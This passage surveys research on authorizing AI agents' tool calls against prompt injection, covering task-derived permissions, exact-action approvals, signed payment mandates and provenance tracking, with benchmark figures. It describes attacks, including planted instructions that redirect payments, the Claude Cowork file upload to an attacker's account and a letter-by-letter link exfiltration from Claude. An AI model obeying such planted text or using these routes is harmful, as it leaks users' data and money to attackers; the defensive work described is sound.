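2. A language model at each bank translates the task into a short program. Ordinary software then works out which calls that bank should expect. Chase should expect a single transfer to Citi, for the balance divided by four.
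3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi signs its answer, so the agent can't invent a different figure.
4. The agent asks Chase to make the payment. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100. If the agent tries to pay $101, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user.

The model that translates the task receives only the task and the tool descriptions, so an instruction planted in a document can't reach it unless someone has copied that instruction into the task.

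The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks, mostly adapted from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls designed to depart from those tasks. Some calls changed a recipient or an amount, and others used the wrong tool or skipped a condition. When the tasks spelled out every necessary detail, PAuth authorized all 100 without further questions. With the original wording, it authorized 71. The other 29, such as "add her to the necessary channels", were vague or told the agent to look something up, so PAuth asked the user.

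PAuth caught all 634 departures, but the paper uses "blocked" to mean that the system asked the user for permission, so the result doesn't show that a user would refuse. The researchers also assume that the user reads every task carefully before submitting it and that the services translate it correctly. They inspected the derived rules for all 100 tasks and found no errors, though they say the tasks were favourable. Each translation cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents, and every service involved has to pay for its own and gets to read the user's task.

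PAuth improves on an ordinary scope when the task determines the right value, as it does for a recipient or a payment. But a model has to write a release summary, and PAuth represents anything a model must produce with a placeholder that matches no actual value. Its rules would therefore send every summary, honest or harmful, to the user for approval. The agent could avoid the interruption by writing the summary first and including it in the task the user signs, but the user would still have to approve the words.

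### Whether a smallest permission exists

Even software that understood a task perfectly might not find a single smallest permission for it. Xu (2026) checked this in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, using tables from Google and Microsoft that list which permissions allow which operations.

A grant is a set of permissions, and its footprint is every operation those permissions allow. If M(s) is the set of operations that permission s allows, the footprint of a grant F is

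A(F) = ⋃ M(s), for every s in F.

The grant is sufficient for a task T if it allows everything the task needs, that is, if T ⊆ A(F). It is minimal if no other sufficient grant has a footprint strictly inside its own. A task can have several minimal grants, each of which allows something the others don't.

For example, an agent that needs to read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, could use either of two minimal grants. The `bigquery` permission allows 286 operations across 10 services, including 144 that make changes. The `cloud-platform.read-only` permission allows 565 operations across 27 services, and Xu counts 61 as making changes. Someone worried about an agent altering data would prefer the read-only permission, but `bigquery` is better for limiting how many operations and services it can reach.

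In Google's tables, 3.2% of 2,822 tasks had no single smallest grant. In Microsoft Graph, which covers services such as Outlook and Teams, the share was between 29.8% and 33.3%, depending on the type of access. For example, an agent that needs to edit a message in a Teams channel could use a minimal grant that allows 6 operations or another that allows 265.

This is a problem for Microsoft's permissions, but Google's figure suggests that better-designed permissions can mostly avoid it. Xu also found that asking for permissions gradually works well with Google's tables. Software that took the narrowest option at each step ended up with a grant as small as possible for the whole job in 98.8% to 99.5% of 23,448 simulated workflows.

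Xu generated the tasks by grouping related operations, so the percentages don't show how often real agents face this choice. The tables also don't record finer limits, such as access to a single chat channel, so the smallest available permission can still be far broader than the task.

Xu also asked six frontier models to choose among sufficient grants for Microsoft tasks, with instructions to grant as little extra access as possible. They chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but the one with the fewest operations in only 74.1%. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was no worse than the one chosen on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. That person would need to know what each permission gives access to, which a harmless-sounding name such as `cloud-platform.read-only` may not reveal.

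### Sharing only what everyone in the channel may see

The permissions a task calls for can also depend on who will read the result. South imagines a chief financial officer who lets an agent answer questions in a chat channel. The agent can read salary data because the officer can, so it may reveal salaries to everyone in the channel, even without an attacker. South notes that agents have no standard way to restrict themselves to the permissions that all members of a channel share.

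In *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, Kolhe (2026) proposes working out which permissions all members of a channel share before the agent retrieves anything. If one member can't see a salary file, the agent can't open it while working in that channel. This is more dependable than searching a finished answer for salaries, because the agent never has the figures. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells systems for managing permissions, but the argument doesn't depend on buying one.

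For the release summary, the rule would stop the agent from reading a private conversation and repeating it in #releases. But if a contractor in the channel can't open the release notes, the agent can't read them either, even if the summary would contain nothing confidential. The company would then have to make an exception, remove the contractor from the channel or let them open the notes. It would also need accurate records of who may see what.

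Kolhe presents the Slack link-preview leak as an example of the same problem, because nobody checked whether the attacker was allowed to receive the data. But the attacker wasn't a member of the channel, so a calculation based on the channel's members would not have included the attacker. The rule would reduce what the agent could leak, but a product plan that every employee may read could still leave the company in a web address.

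### Withholding a way out

A stricter version of this view removes whole abilities from an agent instead of trimming each one. Willison calls the following combination the "lethal trifecta":

- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker may have written
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data away

He advises people who combine tools from different sources never to give one agent all three. An agent asked to summarise release notes could easily have them. Other people may be able to edit the notes, the user's token may open private messages, and Slack may fetch any link in the post. The agent must read the notes to do its job, so the company has to remove its access to private messages or turn off link previews.

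Willison thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest of the three to remove without making an agent much less useful. He praises ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI began rolling out to personal accounts in June 2026, for limiting outbound requests with fixed rules that an attacker can't get around by persuading the model. OpenAI warns on its help page that planted text can still reach ChatGPT in this mode and make its answers less accurate. OpenAI's head of security recommends the mode for people at unusually high risk, because it removes some functionality.

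Blocking every route by which an agent could leak data is difficult in practice. By default, Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, could contact only sites on an approved list, which included Anthropic's service for developers. Researchers at PromptArmor planted an instruction containing an attacker's key to that service, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account there.

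Anthropic's ordinary Claude chat would open a web address only if the user had typed it, a search had returned it, or it appeared on a page Claude had already opened. Ayush Paul got around this by building a site with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet and telling Claude to find the user's profile by following the links one letter at a time. The sequence of visits spelled out the user's name, and the same method revealed their home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped Claude from following links on the pages it fetches.

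Better models might make such strictness unnecessary. Anthropic commissioned a test of Claude Code's auto mode, in which the agent works without asking the user to approve each step, and published the results in August 2026. None of 720 attempted attacks succeeded against three of Anthropic's newest models. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He also described an attack, using a malicious software package, that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. He said he would keep looking for ways to run agents without access to anything that could cause harm.

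Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in 2025, closely resembles the trifecta. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, or another reliable check should validate its actions. The rule covers more than data theft, because deleting a file or making a payment counts as changing something.

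Some useful jobs need all three. An agent that answers customers' emails about their accounts has to read what strangers write, look up private records and send replies. Meta's rule still allows this, but only with supervision that a company may have bought the agent to avoid.

The release summary doesn't have this problem. A company could give the agent only the release notes and permission to post in #releases. The agent would then have untrusted input and the ability to post, but no other private data. This satisfies both Willison's advice and Meta's rule, so neither would require anyone to check the post. But if an attacker has edited the notes, the agent could still tell the whole channel to re-verify their passwords at the attacker's link.

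## The view that each exact action needs its own approval

A token that lets an agent post in #releases covers a password scam as well as an honest summary. Some researchers and designers of payment systems would instead approve one fully specified action at a time. The agent writes the summary, someone approves those exact words for that channel, and the approval covers nothing else. Such an *exact-action approval* is usually valid only once and for a short time.

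Its supporters argue that this protects against planted text whenever that text changes the message. The approver sees any change made before approval, and the software refuses to send a message changed afterwards because it no longer matches what was approved. Nobody has to recognise the attack, and the check catches the model's own mistakes in the same way. The approach is less convenient for the user, since the agent has to finish each message before asking, and every message needs a new approval.

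### The precedent in payment law

European banks already have to work this way. When a customer pays someone online, the bank often asks for proof of identity, such as a code from the customer's phone. According to EBA, the European Banking Authority, the law requires the bank to link that proof to a specific amount and a specific payee. Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, gives the details:

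- The payer must know the amount and the payee.
- The code must be specific to both.
- The code that the bank accepts must correspond to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
- Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

Suppose a customer approves €50 for an electrician and malware then changes the payee. The code is valid only for paying the electrician, so the bank must reject the payment. The bank must also protect what the customer sees on the screen, because malware that altered the display could trick the customer into approving a payment to a thief. The regulation leaves the choice of technology open, and its preamble (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018) allows one-time passwords, digital signatures and other cryptographic proofs.

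The rule is looser for a batch of payments, where the code has to match only the total and the list of payees. Swapping two employees' salaries within a payroll batch would change neither, so the code would still be valid. For a single payment, approving the amount and the payee is usually enough. A chat message has no such short list of important fields, so an approval has to cover the whole text.

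### Signed mandates for shopping agents

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, applies the same idea to agents that shop. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that today's payment systems assume a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. When an agent makes the purchase instead, the merchant can't tell whether the user wanted that particular purchase. AP2 addresses this with a *mandate*, a signed record of what the user authorized. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes authentication standards.

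AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. When the user is present, a purchase goes like this:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout.
2. The agent sends the details to a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code without a language model.
3. The user looks at the purchase and approves it, for example with a fingerprint.
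4. The trusted surface signs two mandates, one for the merchant about the goods and one for the payment companies about the money. Both include a fingerprint of the merchant's checkout.
5. The merchant and the payment processor check that the mandates match that checkout. Each then returns a signed receipt.

The worked example in AP2's *Agent Authorization* is the purchase of an adult Holland Lop rabbit for $150. If the agent tried to use the mandate for a checkout with two rabbits, the fingerprint wouldn't match and the merchant would have to refuse.

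In the example, the agent builds one object with the text the user will see and another with the mandates the user will sign. If the two objects don't match, a manipulated agent could show the user one rabbit and get a signature for two. Under AP2, the trusted surface displays the contents of the mandates, so it needs to make sure that the two objects agree.

AP2 also has a mode for users who aren't there to approve the final purchase. A user might say "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". The user signs those limits in advance, and the agent later signs the exact purchase with its own key. The merchant checks that the purchase is within the limits and must refuse if it doesn't understand one of them. The merchant can also ask the user to come back and confirm. This mode is more convenient, but the user no longer approves the exact action. Like the $500 limit in a structured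 permission request (RFC 9396), the user's limits allow every purchase that fits them, including ones the user wouldn't have wanted.

### From a tool call to a one-time approval

According to AP2's documentation, the same model could work for actions other than payments. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) describes a general version, in which a trusted service signs a short-lived pass for one action. This version could work as follows for the release summary.

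**Put the call in a standard form.** The same call can look different in different programs, because one may put the channel first and another the text. The software therefore writes it in one agreed way. UCP (the Universal Commerce Protocol), a shopping protocol that works with AP2, requires a standard called JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which fixes the order of the fields and removes optional spaces. The call becomes:

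```json
{"arguments":{"channel":"C_RELEASES","text":"Version 4.2 is out. It fixes the login bug and speeds up search."},"name":"send_message"}
```

The channel appears as an ID because somebody could rename #releases, or give that name to a different channel.

A hash function turns text of any length into a short string, called a hash, that serves as the text's fingerprint. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash when the function is a modern one.

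**Approve and sign it.** The approver sees the message and its destination. A trusted issuer, which the agent doesn't control, then signs a pass like this one (all the values are invented, and the hash is shortened):

```json
{
  "user": "U_PRIYA",
  "action_hash": "9f3c...e21b",
  "destination": "C_RELEASES",
  "expires": "15:10",
  "nonce": "7d41c0"
}
```

The *nonce* is a number the issuer uses only once. The signature covers every field, so changing the expiry time would also make the pass invalid.

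When the agent tries to post, software outside the model rebuilds the call from what it is actually about to send, hashes it again, and compares the result with the hash in the pass. The software must not rely on a hash supplied by the agent.

The software marks the approval as used by recording its nonce, and refuses any later call with the same nonce. Wang's system checks that the nonce is unused and marks it as used in one database transaction, so two copies of the agent can't use the same approval at the same moment.

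| What the agent tries to send | What happens |
|---|---|
| The approved message | The software sends it once |
| The same call with its fields in another order | The software sends it, because the standard form is the same |
| "Version 4.2 is unsafe" instead of "Version 4.2 is out" | The hash is different, so the software refuses |
| The approved message in #general | The hash and the destination are different, so the software refuses |
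| The approved message a second time | The nonce is already used, so the software refuses |
| The approved message at 15:11 | The pass has expired, so the software refuses |

Any edit changes the hash and voids the approval, whether it corrects a spelling mistake or adds a phishing link. Having to approve a spelling correction is annoying, but a rule that let small edits through would have to decide which ones are harmless, and even a one-word edit can be unsafe.

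Wang tested the system on 4,800 uploads to Microsoft's Azure storage. All of them completed, and the stored files matched what the approval service had approved. The experiment mainly measured speed. With 32 workers running at once and approvals prepared in advance, 95% of the final checks took less than about 10 milliseconds, compared with 334 milliseconds when the software requested approval at the last moment. But the average upload took 2.0 seconds overall instead of 0.5, because each approved upload had to wait for the rest of its batch. Preparing approvals early helps only when the agent has finished the content and would have been waiting to send it anyway, for example if the summary is ready an hour before the release.

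### The same message can have a different effect

Suppose the approved summary ends with a link to the full release notes. After the user approves it, an attacker adds a fake login form to that page. The message hasn't changed, so its hash still matches and the software posts it. The user approved only the web address, and colleagues who open it will now see the fake form. The hash covers the characters that the software sends, but the harm comes from their effect, which can change after approval.

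*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses this problem for actions such as changes to software. A patch is a set of edits to a program's files, and applying the same patch to different starting versions can produce different programs. The paper's system, CXI, therefore approves the patch's effect on a particular version. The approval identifies the starting version, the files, and their contents before and after the patch. If the project changes after approval, CXI refuses the patch even though its text is the same. For a database command, the approval likewise covers the database's structure and the role that will run the command.

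The main test of these approvals used 400 runs in which an agent worked on a code repository. They ended as follows:

| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent completed the task safely | 231 |
| The software couldn't parse the model's output | 73 |
| The proposed change received no approval | 61 |
| The approved change ran but didn't complete the task | 35 |

No action got through without the required authority in any of the 400 runs. Santos-Grueiro also ran 720 episodes in AgentDojo under six conditions and found no such failures among the 204 actions that CXI approved and released.

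These zeros are good evidence that the system enforces its approvals, but not that the approvals are good ones. In these tests, checking programs called validators decided which effects to approve, and the paper states that CXI doesn't judge whether an effect is desirable. The tests also don't make clear how much CXI interferes with users' tasks. Only 231 of 400 runs (58%) ended in safe completion, but some of the failures would have happened without CXI. In AgentDojo, agents safely completed 199 of the 720 episodes, but that total combines all six conditions.

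Someone also has to write the validators, and each kind of action may need its own. Santos-Grueiro's policies covered 24 kinds of action and came with 141 validator tests. A first audit found 18 problems, nine of them serious. For instance, the policy hadn't marked some payloads as needing approval, even though they could change how a system behaved.

The method suits a repository well because the software can identify the exact version it is about to change. It works less well for a linked web page. The approval could include a hash of the page, and the software could fetch the page again just before posting, but the attacker could still change it afterward. It would be safer to attach a fixed copy of the release notes or leave out the link. The audience can also change after the approval. If an outside contractor joins #releases, the message reaches someone the user didn't have in mind,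 unless the approval also covers the list of members.

### A retry can post the message twice

Agents often repeat an action when they don't know whether it worked. Suppose Slack posts the summary but its reply gets lost. The agent sees a timeout and tries again, but the old approval has been used, so it asks for another. The issuer may then sign a new approval for the same message with a new nonce. Both approvals are valid and single-use, but the summary appears twice. A duplicate summary is only embarrassing, but a duplicate payment, like the one in Hagverdiyev's pilot, can be expensive.

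Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, measured how often agents do this. They gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions and simulated four kinds of uncertain outcome, with three runs for each combination. That made 10,152 runs in total. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of them:

| What went wrong | Runs with a repeated action |
|---|---|
| The confirmation got lost | 58% |
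| The request timed out | 46% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
| The agent restarted or handed over the task | 24% |

The rates don't show how often agents repeat themselves in ordinary use, because the researchers made every outcome uncertain. Retrying is often sensible, since the first attempt may have failed. But a system that tracks only which tokens have been used can't distinguish a retry from a new decision by the user. In the experiment, such a system rejected every reused token but issued a new one for each of the 4,036 repeats.

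The researchers' alternative, CapLease, keeps a record of the approval itself. It identifies an approval by the action, the user's confirmation and the number of times the user agreed to it. For one post, it works like this:

1. When the user confirms the message, the system creates a record and marks it "issued". If the agent asks again on the strength of the same confirmation, it gets the existing record.
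2. Just before contacting Slack, the software marks the record "prepared" and attaches a key to the request. Only one copy of the agent can do this.
3. When a receipt with the same key comes back, the software marks the record "committed".
4. If no receipt comes, the software tries again with the same key. A service that recognises the key returns the earlier result without posting again.

The system prevented duplicates in all the main tests, including 12,000 in which the researchers killed and restarted the software at awkward moments. But step 4 depends on the service, and some actions happened twice when the researchers used a service that ignored the key. If the service doesn't report whether a message went out, the agent's own records can't settle it.

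Exact approval alone doesn't solve this. The researchers also tested SUDP, an earlier system that grants permission to perform one exact operation once. It rejected reused grants but issued a new one each time the agent asked. An ordinary server that kept the same records as CapLease did just as well without giving the agent a signed description of the action, so the protection comes from the records. A signed approval is mainly useful when one organization's software issues it and another's checks it.

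If the software responds to a timeout by asking the user to confirm again, a second click may count as a second decision, so the prompt must reuse the first confirmation's ID. The standard form also has to treat equivalent calls as the same action, even when they differ in more than the order of their fields. In a test on 324 pairs of equivalent calls, the system initially treated 13.9% as different actions. Rules written for each tool reduced this to 0.9%, and the system treated none of 324 pairs with different effects as the same action.

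In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for companies, applies similar rules outside payments. In one example, an employee asks an assistant for permission to view a dashboard. She confirms one request for one dashboard, and the system accepts it once. If the reply gets lost, an identical retry returns the original tracking number. Asking for a different dashboard or more access requires a new confirmation. Vuppala recommends simulating the lost reply before launch to check that only one request exists afterwards.

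### A valid approval can turn up in the wrong place

An approval can also leak through logs. Developers often log requests to find faults, and someone who can read the logs may be able to copy an approval and present it again. Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) examined this risk for AP2's mandates in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*. They simulated three attacks: using a mandate twice for the same purchase, using it for a different task or merchant, and redirecting it to a different context.

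They compared a basic checker, which verified the signature and expiry time, with a stricter one that also checked a context hash and a nonce it would accept only once. The hash was made from the identities of the task, agent and merchant, along with the permitted scope. They also tested each added check separately.

| Checks | Same-purchase replay | Different task or merchant | Redirected context |
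|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry | Gets through | Gets through | Gets through |
| With the nonce | Stopped | Gets through | Gets through |
| With the context hash | Gets through | Stopped | Stopped |
| With both | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

The basic checker stopped 0% of the attacks, while the full one stopped 100% and rejected no legitimate requests. Checking took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second, mostly to verify the signature. The checker needed at most about 12 megabytes of memory because it could delete each nonce after its mandate expired.

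The dramatic percentages follow almost directly from the design, because a checker will accept the same mandate twice unless it remembers which ones have been used. The useful finding is that neither addition can replace the other and that both add little overhead.

The basic checker is also weaker than AP2's v0.2 rules require. Those rules require the merchant to compare the mandate with the checkout it signed, which should prevent someone from using the mandate at a different shop. The rules on repeated use look less secure. When the user has approved only limits, AP2 forbids the shopping agent from reusing a mandate unless the merchant has rejected the first attempt. This makes the agent responsible for compliance, although the same document regards it as a potential attacker. A record kept by the merchant or the payment company would be more dependable.

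For the release summary, the context should include the company's workspace, the particular agent and the channel. Someone who copied the approval from a log could post only the approved words, but they might post them before version 4.2 was ready. Tying the approval to a secret key that only the agent's software holds would prevent that. All the checkers must also share one record of used nonces. Wang points out that if two regions keep separate databases, each could accept a copy of the same pass.

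### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that the issuer approved this action and that nobody has changed the approval since. With a shared record of used approvals, the software can also ensure that it admits the action only once. But approving the action may still have been a mistake. If a planted instruction makes the agent write "re-verify your password here" and the user approves it, the hash matches, the signature is valid and the message goes out. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their checker can't stop a manipulated agent from obtaining a valid mandate for a harmful purchase. Under exact approval, an attacker must get a bad message approved, which is harder than secretly altering a message only if the approver reads it.

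The value of the signature also depends on the accuracy of the information behind it, because signing a false description would protect it from tampering without correcting it. Xu and colleagues gave their system deliberately false descriptions of tools and sources. When a description wrongly said that a tool could only read data, 97.1% of 9,584 security tests ended in an unsafe action. When the system wrongly treated outside text as coming from the user, the figure was 94.1%. With correct descriptions, there were no unsafe actions.

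The agent must not be able to approve its own actions. Vuppala writes that a confirmation means nothing if the agent can click the approve button. For riskier requests, he recommends something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey tap or a biometric check. AP2 similarly requires companies that sign mandates for their own agents to keep the signing key where the agents can't access it.

An approval also doesn't prove that the action happened. The software might crash after marking the nonce as used but before contacting Slack, leaving a record of a message that nobody received. Wang therefore keeps the record of permission separate from the evidence of what happened at the destination. In the Azure test, that evidence came from downloading each file and comparing it with the approved version. An agent that posts a release summary could check the channel afterwards to confirm that the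 message is there.

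## The view that sensitive arguments must come from trusted sources

Exact approval requires someone to look at every action, and Shi, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Progent* that a user who has to approve every call gains little from having an agent. Software could do part of the checking. If a user asks an agent to pay $100 to BillPay, a program can compare the recipient in the proposed payment with the one in the request. The program allows the payment without asking the user if the two match, and refuses it if the agent has picked up a different account from an email.

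This kind of check uses *provenance*, the record of which source a value came from. It applies mainly to *sensitive arguments*, such as a recipient, an amount or a web address, which determine whom an action affects and how. Each must come from the user or a source the user named. The user can then say "pay the bill in this file" without knowing the amount in advance, an instruction that is hard to express in a structured permission request.

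Provenance rules especially target *within-tool attacks*, in which planted text changes only the arguments to the expected tool. Unlike a token that permits payments, a provenance rule can block a payment to the attacker while allowing one to BillPay.

Once a language model has read both the user's request and an attacker's email, nobody can say for certain which of them led to the account number in its next tool call. The designs below differ mainly in how they get around this problem.

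### Planning before anyone opens the document

A team that included creators of AgentDojo published a system called CaMeL in 2025. It uses two models, so that the one choosing the actions never sees untrusted text. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, describe its workings, which would go roughly like this for the release summary:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the release notes, and writes a short program.
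2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When a step involves making sense of free text, the interpreter gives the text to a second, "quarantined" model, which can't call tools.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from that value inherits the tags.

The program might be as follows (the names are invented):

```python
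notes = read_document("Release notes 4.2")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this for colleagues", notes)
send_message(channel="#releases", text=summary)
```

The planning model chooses the channel before any software opens the notes. An instruction in the notes to post somewhere else reaches only the quarantined model, which can't post anything.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces this arrangement to the "Dual LLM" pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. The pattern suits tasks whose steps are clear from the request. It works less well for a request such as "do whatever is on my to-do list", because the planning model can't choose the tools until it has the contents of the list.

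### Labels for trust and secrecy

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses the same pattern but lets the planning model see more. FIDES gives every piece of data two labels. One says whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were, and

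readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text based on both. Kolhe's rule for shared channels is similar, but it applies before the agent retrieves anything, whereas FIDES compares the labels with the audience just before sending.

FIDES labels a model's output as if the model had used all of its input, because nobody can tell which parts it used. This is safe but very restrictive. After an ordinary agent reads one untrusted email, everything it proposes is labeled untrusted, so the software has to refuse any action with serious consequences. When the researchers enforced such labels on an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, the share of AgentDojo's Slack tasks it completed fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

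To avoid this, FIDES stores untrusted results in variables. The planning model receives only a name, such as `#read_emails_0`, which it can pass to a tool or to the quarantined model. Trusted parts of the same result stay visible. For tasks that depend on what the agent finds, the planning model can send the quarantined model a question with a limited set of answers. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request in their email, the quarantined model can return "true" or "false" for whether an email contains one. Planted text may make that answer wrong, but the answer can't contain instructions for the planning model.

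Without enforcement, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent, while none succeeded against FIDES with its rules enforced. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes against FIDES, all in the Slack tasks, but the researchers checked these by hand and decided they weren't real injections. FIDES completed 47.6% of the Slack tasks with GPT-4o and 54.3% with o1, a stronger reasoning model, while the unprotected agents completed 93.3% and 87.6%. Many of the failures across the benchmark were refusals the researchers intended. For example, several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

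Costa and colleagues explain that a rule could require a message's recipient to be trusted while allowing its text to come from an untrusted source. But for most actions, the rules they tested checked only that the decision to make the call was trusted, and ignored the labels on the arguments. The zero is therefore better evidence for keeping untrusted text away from the planning model than for checking each recipient.

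FIDES also doesn't cover what an outsider could learn from *which* calls the agent makes, as in Ayush Paul's letter-by-letter attack on Claude. Preventing this would mean blocking almost every outside action once the agent has read anything private, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

### Rules about the values of arguments

Unlike CaMeL and FIDES, which change how the agent works, Shi and colleagues' Progent leaves the agent unchanged and puts a check between it and its tools. The check applies rules about tool names and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules for each task and updates them as the agent gathers more information.

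In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. The first set of rules, based only on the request, lets the agent search for that email and do nothing else.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's Slack. The agent needs more tools, so the model proposes new rules. These widen what the agent may do, so they need approval.
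3. The agent looks up the user's Slack handle, which is `alice`. The model narrows the Slack rule to `send_slack_msg(to=alice, body=*)`, where the asterisk means that any text will do. Narrowing takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. If it fools the model into proposing a rule for sending email, that widens the permissions again, and the approver can refuse.

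A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, compares the old and new rules. If A(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

In AgentDojo, only 6% of updates failed this test and needed approval. That is much less work for the user than approving every call.

The solver compares how much the rules allow, but it doesn't check where the values came from. If an attacker tampered with the result of the Slack lookup in step 3, the model might narrow the recipient to the attacker's handle. The solver would accept this because a rule that allows one recipient is stricter than a rule that allows any recipient. Progent's limits on argument values are useful, but they can't guarantee that the values came from a trusted source.

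With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing utility. In that test, the researchers set Progent to approve every request for wider permissions, as a careless user might. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attacks succeeded. Rules written from the user's request alone, and never updated, reduced the rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from information available before the agent read anything an attacker could have edited.

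*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on the quality of its rules, and that planted text might cause an update that loosens them. The solver's check addresses the second objection if the approver is careful. Shi and colleagues also say that Progent doesn't cover attacks that use only the permissions the task needs or that affect only the agent's text.

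### Three ways to bind an argument

ToolFence, the system that Li and colleagues built, writes rules for each task as Progent does, but it also checks where values came from. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a model turns the user's request into a list of permitted calls. This model sees only the request and tool descriptions that the operator controls, so an attacker can't influence it through a malicious MCP server's description of its tools. It gives each argument one of three *bindings*:

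| Binding | What the software checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed by the request | The value is exactly the one in the user's request, or in a trusted record chosen before the task began | The $100 the user asked to pay |
| Derived from a named source | The value appeared in the result of a particular tool call during this session | The recipient named in a bill |
| Free | Nothing | The wording of a message |

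Only non-sensitive arguments can be free. Each permitted call also has a budget, the number of times the agent may make it.

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. In simplified form, the permission would be:

```
send_money
  amount:     fixed by the request ($100)
  recipient:  derived from the bill file
  uses left:  1
```

The agent reads the bill, which names BillPay. It then reads other content in which an attacker has planted an instruction to pay Mallory. The software records both names and their sources, but the agent never gains permission to pay a payee by reading its name.

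- If the agent proposes `send_money(Mallory, 100)`, the software refuses, because Mallory's name didn't come from the bill.
- If the agent proposes `send_money(BillPay, 100)`, the software reserves the one available use and sends the payment. Once it has a receipt, it marks the use as spent.
- If the agent proposes the same payment again, the software refuses because no uses remain.
- If the agent proposes a payment before it has read the bill, the software refuses because it has nothing to compare the recipient with.

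If the software can't determine whether a payment went through, it keeps the use reserved until someone finds out. This should prevent duplicate payments like the one in Hagverdiyev's pilot.

The software also keeps track of how far the task has progressed. It allows a call only if

Authorization requires that the task is at the right stage, the tool and its effect match, the arguments match their bindings, and at least one use is left.

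This check does not use a language model. When the agent needs to make a call that is not on the original list, a separate model reviews the call.

Li and colleagues tested these conditions on 285 unauthorized proposals, drawn from AgentDojo's banking tasks and a second benchmark called Agent Security Bench (ASB). Checking the tool alone stopped 31. Checking the source of the arguments stopped another 23, checking the stage another 113, and checking the budget another 113. These counts understate the importance of the source check, because the researchers deliberately added proposals that came at the wrong stage or repeated an earlier call. The software refused none of the 227 legitimate proposals.

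The remaining five got through, all in one task where the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord". ToolFence treats the user's request as trusted, so it allowed the account. Li and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of provenance, since software can't distinguish an account the user chose from one an attacker talked the user into naming.

Derived values have a similar problem. The software can confirm that a recipient came from the bill, but not that the bill is genuine. If the attacker wrote or edited the bill, Mallory's account still comes from the source the user named.

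### How often within-tool attacks succeed

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks. With Alibaba's Qwen3-max as the agent's model, the results were:

| Benchmark | Where the attack comes from | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ToolFence | Utility, no defence | Utility, ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Text planted in data | 21.2% | 0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
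| ASB | Planted text and false memories | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | Text spread across a long task | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

The utility figures are for tasks without an attack. During AgentDojo attacks, the protected agent completed 62.1% of its users' tasks, compared with 55.2% for the unprotected one. ToolFence also stopped every AgentDojo attack when the agent ran on the other three models the researchers tried.

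An overall attack success rate can hide a weakness to within-tool attacks, because most of AgentDojo's attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't. Li and colleagues compared the calls required by the user's task and the attacker's goal in each of 629 pairs. In 524 pairs, the attack was *cross-tool*, meaning the attacker needed at least one extra tool. In another 85, it was within-tool, meaning the attacker needed only the same tools with different sensitive arguments. The other 20 involved no harmful call that the researchers could compare.

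The defence Tool Filter shows why the split matters. Before the agent starts, a model removes every tool that the task doesn't seem to need. This reduced overall attack success with Qwen3-max from 21.2% to 1.5%, but Li and colleagues found it noticeably weaker against within-tool attacks, since the tool the attacker needs is still available. They describe the attack success rate against ToolFence as near zero for both kinds.

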